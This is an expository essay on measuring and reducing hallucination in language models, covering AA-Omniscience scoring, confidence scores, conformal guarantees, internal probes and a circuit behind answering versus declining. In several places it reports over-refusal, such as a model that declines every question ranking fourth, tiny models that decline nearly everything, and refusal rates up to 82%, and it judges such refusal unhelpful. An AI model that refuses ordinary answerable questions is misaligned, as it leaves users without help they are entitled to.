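Let *N* be the number of questions, *c* the number a model answers correctly, and *i* the number it answers incorrectly. The remaining questions are those it declines or gets only partially right. The three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}$$

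The net score, which Artificial Analysis used to call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, or if it declines every question.

The hallucination rate has a smaller denominator than the other two measures. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between them, 12%, is the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, and 12 out of 21 is a hallucination rate of about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The 57% is nearly five times the share of all questions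 the model answered wrongly, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers are false.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes this mistake. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and defines the second figure as a share of all answers, so the two would add up to 142%. Under the correct definition, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions. This fits the net score of 13 reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

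Even on the correct definition, the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it learned the answer to one of those 9, it would make no additional mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, or from 57% to 60%. The rate also compares models on different questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers only the hardest fifth of the test, while a weaker model's includes many questions that Fable 5.2 answers easily. The rate is a fair measure of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but a poor measure of how much false information a user will receive. A better measure of that is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is its accuracy minus its net score.

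The quirk also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example, learning the new answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy and subtracts 0.14 through the rate, so it slightly lowers the model's index score. Still, including the rate partly addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that penalties for guessing appear only in side tests.

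The net score has a different weakness. Each error subtracts one point, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. Artificial Analysis suggests that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point, so that a model with some knowledge would more easily beat one that always refuses. That would make the leaderboard more sensible, but a pharmacist needs a larger penalty, because the harm from a wrong dose far outweighs the benefit of a correct one.

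### Which model suits which cost of error

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, about the same as Fable 5.2's. It ranks Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy but doesn't give Astra's figure. The three highest accuracies on the leaderboard are 79%, 78% and 77%, all for Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so Astra's is at most about 77%. At 77% accuracy, Astra would answer about 14% of all questions wrongly, and that share would be higher if its accuracy were lower.

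Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort, the lowest on the current leaderboard. At high effort the rate was 11% in October, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also placed it first on AA-Omniscience. Carbon's accuracy can be at most about two-thirds at either setting, well below Fable 5.2's. A model that guesses so little has a net score only slightly below its accuracy, and neither setting is among the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64.

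The table gives the points each model would score per 100 questions if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, 3 or 9. Only Fable 5.2's accuracy is published. For the other models, the table assumes accuracies close to the highest consistent with the leaderboard, and the last row shows Carbon with a much lower accuracy.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
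|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 77% (assumed) | 13.6% | 63 | 36 | −45 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 67% (assumed) | 3.6% | 63 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 65% (assumed) | 1.4% | 64 | 61 | 52 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 50% (assumed) | 2% | 48 | 44 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is the best choice when an error does no more harm than a correct answer does good. This is roughly true for an analyst collecting leads that a colleague will check anyway, because a false lead wastes a few minutes, while a missed one may never be recovered. When an error does three times as much harm, Carbon at medium effort is the better choice even if it knows only half the answers. Once an error outweighs about 6.6 correct answers, Fable 5.2 would do better on this test by refusing every question. An error does far more harm than that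 for a pharmacist who has the label on the shelf, so she should prefer the model that guesses least, even though she will have to check the label more often.

She might not have been able to get it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The earlier Gemini 4 Argon also has a 4% rate, at high effort.

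The table assumes that each model would behave the same way whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, because the benchmark's prompt doesn't state one. A user who stated a penalty of 9 in the prompt could probably get Fable 5.2 to decline more often, though the experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that it still wouldn't decline often enough.

The leaderboard scores for Fable 5.2 do not come entirely from one model, because Anthropic routes requests that its safety filters flag to an older model, and the scores include this fallback. For the predecessor, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback produced about 4% of the output across the whole index. The scores therefore measure the combined service, which is also what customers get.

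### From launch to late 2026

Only three of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch results had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that it knew less than its main rivals but scored higher because it guessed less. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 48%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both answered 39% correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly half of all the questions, which gives it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6.

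The ranking also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The launch results therefore favored Grok 4 for a hospital and Claude 4.1 Opus for a law firm.

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after launch, despite its 88% hallucination rate, because its accuracy was much higher than the other models'. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, or about 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) later gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, 7 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which must therefore have scored 33. A hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 33 imply an accuracy of about 55%, practically the same as Gemini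 3 Pro's 54%. The share of wrong answers, however, fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%.

This is encouraging, because reducing fabricated answers usually reduces correct ones too. But the two models may differ in other ways, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the newer one also lost correct answers but had enough additional knowledge to offset the loss.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from Fable 5's 65.4% to 67.2%, the highest on the old question set, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Artificial Analysis notes that the two effects cancel out. As a share of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points. This makes no difference to the score under a penalty of 1, but under any higher penalty Fable 5.1 scores lower than Fable 5.

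As of September 2026, the best net score on the original questions was 44, from GPT-6 Astra at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis. Two months later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised set from which the firm had removed the easiest questions. Scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable, but the revision lowered most scores, so it can hardly explain the rise.

### Size, effort and guessing

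Among models with public weights, accuracy rises clearly with the number of parameters, as Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. Developers seldom disclose the size of closed models, but Elon Musk said in the month AA-Omniscience launched that Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters. Grok 4 ranked first on accuracy at the benchmark's launch.

Artificial Analysis found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two small Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than models of similar or greater size. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a hallucination rate of 51%, beat larger versions of Kimi K2. General ability wasn't a reliable guide either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the firm's broader index at the time but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often.

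Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to tiny models. MiniCPM5-1B (about a billion parameters) had a rate of 1% on the old question set in September 2026, and LFM3-1.7B has 8% on the new one. Models this small can hold few of the answers, so rates that low mean they decline nearly every question. That is honest but of little use to a pharmacist, which is a good reason never to choose a model by its hallucination rate alone. Still, a model doesn't need trillions of parameters to decline questions it can't answer. How readily it declines seems to depend mainly on training.

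More reasoning before the answer helps only slightly. Artificial Analysis reports accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% for Fable 5.2 at its three highest effort settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. In August, it measured Claude Opus 5's accuracy at 60% and 61% at its two highest settings. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra scored one point lower at its second-highest effort setting than at the setting below it, 43 against 44.

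Such small gains would be expected if most of the questions concern arbitrary facts, such as which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas lawsuit, one of the examples in the grading instructions. A model can at best use the extra time to search its memory from another angle or to detect that its first answer was a guess. Extra time doesn't reliably help it detect guesses. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high effort, compared with 4% at medium, possibly because a longer search turns up more plausible candidates. Without the accuracy at each setting, it isn't possible to tell whether the additional guesses were worth making.

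### Closed-book questions and deployed systems

AA-Omniscience's results may not apply to professional tools, because hardly any of them work from memory alone. A legal or clinical assistant searches a database first, and it writes paragraphs in a conversation rather than one-word answers to quiz questions. Its errors may come from misreading a document, which AA-Omniscience does not test.

Artificial Analysis replies that a model needs both knowledge and the ability to recognize its limits to search well. On this view, a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has little knowledge but seldom guesses, may work well with tools because it can hand them the questions it can't answer.

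The argument is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it. A model that abstains when it has no tools might still answer from memory when it can search, if its first answer looks good enough. Another model might guess freely on the benchmark because guessing is its only way to score, yet search diligently when it can. Testing the argument would require giving the same models the same questions with and without search, and checking whether the models that abstained without search were the ones that used it when it was available.

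The firm's other tests give the objection some support. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience but not AA-Briefcase, in which models work through a simulated business project from files, without internet access. Carbon at high effort was rated 1609 there, behind Grok 4.7 (1638), Muse Wonder (1659) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678). AA-Briefcase also rewards analysis and presentation, so this isn't a clean comparison of factual reliability. But a company buying a model to work on its own documents would be wrong to simply choose the leader on closed-book questions. For legal work, Artificial Analysis also runs a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, in which one serious hallucination cancels all credit for a task.

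HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, is closer to how lawyers and doctors use these systems. It asks multi-turn questions on law, medicine, research and coding, and tests models with and without web search. The comparison can separate errors that web search corrects from those that remain. The multi-turn format also means that a model can invent a court case in its first reply and rely on it in its second, which can't happen in a quiz that takes one answer per question.

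AA-Omniscience remains the better test for the narrower question of what a model does when it cannot recall the answer and has no other source. This still happens in tools with search when the search returns nothing useful.

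## The cost of withholding doubtful answers

AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses, but not how many correct answers it would have to withhold to guess less. Yona and colleagues try to quantify this loss. They argue that factual accuracy has improved mostly because models now store more facts, and that models have improved much less at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They conjecture that this second ability is inherently limited. If so, a model can avoid most of its errors only by also withholding many correct answers, a loss they call the "utility tax".

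### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a developer wants the pharmacist's assistant to show a dose only when the dose is probably right. The assistant gives every answer a confidence score and declines to answer when the score is below a threshold set by the developer. Yona and colleagues describe a score that is perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose. A model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 lets every answer through and a threshold of 0.7 blocks every answer, so the developer can't remove the wrong answers without also removing the right ones.

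Filtering depends on discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1.0. Ties count as half, so the constant score of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

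The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer finds that answers scored 0.9 are right only 70% of the time and relabels them 0.7, calibration improves. But if the answers stay in the same order, the filter is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the score comes from

A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the simplest confidence score combines those probabilities over the whole answer. But the probability of a single fact is split among the different ways to phrase it, so "40 mg", "It's 40 mg" and "The maximum is 40 mg a day" may each get a low score even if the model would never give another dose.

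A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reliability of the answer varies between models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports that on medical questions Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and first in calibration. In a variant known as P(True), the developer shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether the leading one is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as the score, instead of a number the model chooses.

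Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get around the phrasing problem by sampling. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each implies the other. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

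$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter. (This version only counts answers. The main version weights them by the model's own probabilities and performs about equally well.) Suppose the pharmacist's assistant gives the maximum dose of three drugs ten times each.

| Drug | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
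|---|---|---|
| A | 40 mg seven times, 60 mg twice, 50 mg once | 0.80 |
| B | six different doses, given 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times | 1.70 |
| C | 60 mg ten times | 0 |

For drug A, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 0.80. If all ten answers gave different doses, the total would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If a developer set the limit at 1, the assistant would answer on drugs A and C and decline on drug B.

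The method can't catch errors that the assistant makes consistently. If the training text contained only an old label for Drug C, the assistant may wrongly answer 60 mg every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when they asked a model what the protein STARD10 does, it answered in different samples that the protein regulates cell growth, the cell's internal skeleton or genetic recombination, when it actually carries lipids. Consistent errors are common in medicine, though. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement between samples as a confidence score on difficult clinical problems, and found that even the best models were overconfident.

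The grouping can also go wrong. One model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and sometimes just to 1998, and the method counted the two answers as disagreeing.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every question.

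### What it costs to remove the errors

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct answers from a distribution that leans high and scores for wrong answers from one that leans low, with a lot of overlap, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. Any remaining difficulty in filtering therefore came from the overlap alone. The scores separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

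The simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28%. The loss becomes negligible (below 5%) only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

The simulation imitates a pattern that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured in real models. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and found that models with only pre-training were well calibrated. If 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Their explanation resembles the one Kalai and colleagues give, that pre-training removes any miscalibration that is easy to fix, but it adds the condition that the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Step-by-step reasoning violates this condition because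 the answer emerges only during the reasoning. Both step-by-step reasoning and post-training by reinforcement learning broke the calibration. Most assistants people use have been through both, so the simulation assumes better calibration than they are likely to have.

It is also generous because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A pharmacist cares more about what share of the answers she sees are wrong, and that share is much higher. The table uses the distributions from the simulation.

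| Policy, per 100 questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| Wrong on 5% of all questions | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| Wrong on 5% of answers given | 2 | 0.1 | 98 | 5% |

After withholding half its correct answers, the model is still wrong in about one in eight of the answers it gives. Reducing that to one in twenty would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers. The exact share depends on the shape of the score distributions. If they are bell curves of equal width, reaching the same target means withholding about 46% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85 and 11% at 0.95.

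Much therefore depends on the AUROC that real systems reach. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Besides the 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues, they cite a study by Savage and colleagues in which GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and one by Kang and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are now old.

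Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on the SimpleQA test, which provides a useful check because it compares the model with itself. By their figures, declining to answer had withheld about 27% of the correct answers the model could have given and prevented about 73% of its errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8, which is within the published range. The share of correct answers withheld was smaller than in the simulation.

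### The empty corner

Yona and colleagues also look for the trade-off in benchmark results. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose sources disagreed, and questions that all the leading models got right. Some of their results:

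| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 23.8% |

Yona and colleagues plot models' accuracy over all questions on the horizontal axis and the share of given answers that are correct on the vertical axis. Models that answer nearly everything lie on the diagonal, and those that withhold more answers lie to its left. The top right corner, where a model would answer many questions correctly and seldom be wrong when it answers, is empty. The researchers interpret this gap as showing what models cannot do.

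I find the plot weaker evidence than the simulation. It compares different models, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 4 withheld answers it knew or knew less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking each model the same questions twice, with and without permission to decline, would settle this. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which tracks newer models, refusal rates had ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling every model not to abstain, but it retired the earlier scores instead of showing both sets side by side.

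Newer models also seem to be moving towards the corner that was empty in 2025, so it may not stay empty. On AA-Omniscience, the share of given answers that were correct rose from roughly 57% for Gemini 3 Pro to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy stayed about the same. For Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, that share would be more than 90% even if the model got only 30% of the questions right. The Carbon figure comes from a different test, though, and the model may be withholding many good answers.

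Yona and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced hallucinations publish the whole curve of correct answers against errors, because a developer can always cut errors by making a model decline more questions. Progress would mean more correct answers at the same error rate.

### Guaranteed error rates

A hospital may want a guaranteed error rate, not just a good average on a benchmark. Conformal methods can provide one by turning any confidence score, good or bad, into a rule for when the model should decline to answer.

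In the version studied by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the developer first runs the model on a set of calibration questions with known answers, and records each answer's score and whether it was right. The developer then tries thresholds, starting from the strictest. For each one, the simplest rule computes an upper limit on the true error rate among the answers that pass:

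$$\text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers that pass and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The developer lowers the threshold until the limit exceeds the target, then uses the last threshold that met it. With δ at 10% and 500 passing answers, the square root adds 5.5 percentage points, so a target of 10% allows at most 4.5% observed errors. A target of 5% would require 600 passing answers with no errors. Kotte also tests formulas that need less data, but across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, even the best could certify only 80 at strict targets.

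Mohri and Hashimoto devised a method that deletes only the doubtful claims from longer answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that they first find, for each calibration answer, the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true. They then choose a threshold high enough for, say, 90% of those answers. A new answer trimmed at that threshold has at least a 90% probability of being entirely true.

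A buyer should read such guarantees closely. A method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues limits the chance that the model both answers and is wrong, the same lenient measure used in the simulation. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among the answers is more useful to users, because they can see whether the model has answered. The guarantee is also an average over questions. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 2% on common drugs and 32% on rare ones, if one answer in ten concerns a rare drug. Cherian and colleagues have extended the approach to give guarantees for separate groups of questions.

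The main assumption is that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A hospital that calibrates its assistant on last year's questions has no guaranteed error rate for questions about a drug approved this spring.

None of this removes the loss. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target for the answers it gives is α. Even with a perfect score, which declines only wrong answers, it has to decline at least

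$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all questions. With 25% errors and a 5% target, that is 21%. The simulated model had to decline 98%. Kotte calls the difference an ordering gap, because it comes from a score that puts answers in the wrong order, and no choice of threshold can repair the order. A perfect score would have no tax at all here, since the declined answers would all be wrong ones.

Better scores reduce the loss. *IntroConformal* (2026), which tests models that describe images, compares two scores under the same guarantee. The models declined far less often with the score that better separated correct from incorrect output. The loss also depends on how a system enforces the guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers made of high-confidence claims instead of deleting claims afterwards. This kept more useful text at the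 same target, especially where the claims depended on one another.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, points out that a system with too few correct answers can't reach its target, however well its scores rank them. It needs a more accurate model, a longer list of candidates or a lower target.

### Better signals inside the model

An obvious alternative to the conjecture is that a model does represent internally whether a statement is true, and researchers are just bad at reading it. Yona and colleagues take this seriously but doubt it, since a single representation would have to cover every obscure fact. They note that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, tend to fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to deliberate violations and found that this training did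 not carry over to hallucinations.

The probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) may have learned something peculiar to the test material. Their reported AUROC of 0.997 or more is one of the later results that look like a refutation, but they were trained and tested within one benchmark at a time. In the same experiment, sampling-based methods never exceeded 0.55, far below what Farquhar and colleagues obtained.

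A probe trained to label answers as right or wrong can pick up shortcuts, such as the length of the answer. To guard against this, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to tell whether the added word fits. They pair every kind of answer equally often with a fitting and an unfitting word, so the probe can't use length or style to predict which it is.

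Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which covers obscure subjects. Ordinary probes did better on the original trivia in two of three models, but worse in five of the six tests on the other datasets. The two kinds of probe also read the model at different points in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models contain a signal of correctness that carries over between datasets. This counts against the strongest form of the scepticism, but the signal is too weak to reduce the number of correct answers withheld along with the wrong ones.

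*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same on a larger scale. It compares 18 ways of judging a claim without outside sources, on nine datasets. Its own method, INTRA, scores the claim at each of the model's middle layers and combines the scores. INTRA had the best average AUROC among the methods applied to three small models, 0.733, just ahead of simply asking the model, at 0.720. Letting the models search the web first gave 0.775. Asking the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 0.840 without any search, but a larger model also knows more, so the gain isn't purely in self-knowledge.

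The finding that fits the conjecture least well comes from finance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined questions to which a model gave the same answer all eight times, like drug C in the table above. On one of its datasets, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output, by 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC. Most of this advantage was present before the model started writing. So a model's internal state can contain evidence against an answer that the model repeats every time. Across all answers, however, the probe's AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.79.

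Some results exceed the usual range. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), a combination of two probes reached 0.89 for the small model Qwen3 4B on one dataset, but only 0.71 and 0.68 on the other two. The evidence so far suggests that signals are improving, but that the best of them work well only on familiar material. Nearly all these probes were applied to small open models, so it is unclear whether the largest models have a cleaner signal, and it is also unclear whether developers can train a model to act on it.

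### Saying how sure the model is

Yona and colleagues propose that a model give its doubtful answers in words that match its actual uncertainty, rather than choose between answering and declining. They call this faithful uncertainty. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each answer in a group, a strict filter discards the whole group, including the 60% that are right, which hedging would keep.

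They measure faithfulness by comparing a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer with the answer's decisiveness. Intrinsic confidence is one minus the share of repeated samples that contradict the answer. Decisiveness is how probable a reader would judge the answer to be from its wording alone, with another language model acting as the reader. The faithfulness of a response is one minus the average gap between the two.

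For drug A, three of the ten samples contradict "40 mg", so the intrinsic confidence is 0.7. If "The maximum is 40 mg" sounds 95% certain, the gap between the two is 0.25 and the faithfulness is 0.75. "It's probably 40 mg" might sound 70% certain, which would make the faithfulness 1. For drug C, an unhedged "The maximum is 60 mg" is almost perfectly faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

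A model that is usually confident would get a high average score by always sounding confident. The researchers therefore average over equal bands of confidence, so that rare doubtful answers count as much as common confident ones. On that scale, wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5, and leading models mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7.

There is reason to expect models to improve at matching their hedges to their own confidence, because anyone can compute that confidence by sampling, without the knowledge of the world needed to match hedges to facts. Early results partly support this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites finished answers so that their hedges fit a measured confidence, and does so better than prompting the model to hedge. But the method can be no better than the confidence score it starts from, and its most robust score needs repeated sampling.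 A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would look faithful without reflecting its confidence in the particular answer.

The paper's claim that the trade-off "dissolves" with this change is too strong. A hedge passes the confidence score on to the reader, but putting the score into words doesn't make it any better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. If the pharmacist ignores every dose marked "probably", she loses the same correct answers that a filter would have removed, and if she accepts them all, she accepts the errors too. The hedge does let her decide whether to accept doubtful answers, a choice a developer would otherwise make for her by setting one threshold for everybody.

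Benchmarks may not reward the change either. Under Haas and colleagues' grading rules, a hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer counts as wrong, just like a confident one.

Yona and colleagues answer two practical objections. The first is that work on uncertainty will take effort away from adding knowledge. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge and that the two kinds of work go together, which seems right. The second is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a hedge can be small, attached to a single date or line of code. This answers the complaint that hedges clutter a response, but leaves open whether people act sensibly on the hedges they see.

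### What people do with a hedge

In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

The form of the warning changes its effect, sometimes for the worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. A single rating for the AI's whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. When the display marked the uncertainty of the relations between items, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking. That would be a problem for a pharmacist, because the hedge is meant to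 make her check the label.

Even when readers understand a hedge, it helps only those who can do better than the model on the doubtful cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions did not improve, because people struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence. The pharmacist who can check the label on the shelf is better placed than these participants were, but a patient asking the same question at home probably isn't.

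People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants difficult questions they could decline to answer. They declined far less often when AI advice was available, even in a 310-person version in which all the advice was wrong. In a further study of 812 people, advice nearly doubled their confidence, and paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to decline.

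## Training models to say they do not know

A language model can answer a question even when its internal state contains evidence that the question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches inside ten models for the parts that determine whether they answer or decline. Developers have tried several kinds of training to change this behavior, and each has drawbacks.

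### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Before a model writes the first piece of its reply, it gives a score to every piece in its vocabulary, and pieces with higher scores are more probable. Nguyen and colleagues split the vocabulary in two. The abstention set *A* contains the pieces that begin a refusal, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient", and the commitment set *C* contains everything else. For a question *x*, the commit-abstain margin is

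$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

where *z*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the score of piece *t*. Suppose that for the pharmacist's question the best opening of an answer scores 12 and the best opening of a refusal scores 10. The margin is 2, so the model leans towards answering, and the first opening is about seven times as probable as the second. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in their full replies 97.6% of the time.

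Nguyen and colleagues tested models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: KUQ (open questions, some with no known answer), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage that may not contain the answer) and MuSiQue (questions that need several documents, one of which may be missing). The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

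To see where the failure happens, they used the fact that a model's components add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its scores. The components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and feed-forward blocks, which process it further. The margin is therefore roughly the sum of each component's contribution.

They gave every component a dial that scaled its output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the model's weights unchanged. An optimiser first set all the dials together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. It then ran twice more from those settings, once with a steady pressure to open every dial and once with one to close them. Most dials followed the pressure, which means their components hardly mattered. Components whose dials stayed open under pressure to close count as commitment-promoting,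 and those whose dials stayed closed under pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. These two groups make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote declining. Through the first 80% of the layers, the running total moved towards answering, whether or not the model eventually declined. When the model correctly declined, the total then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop after that was too small to reverse the rise.

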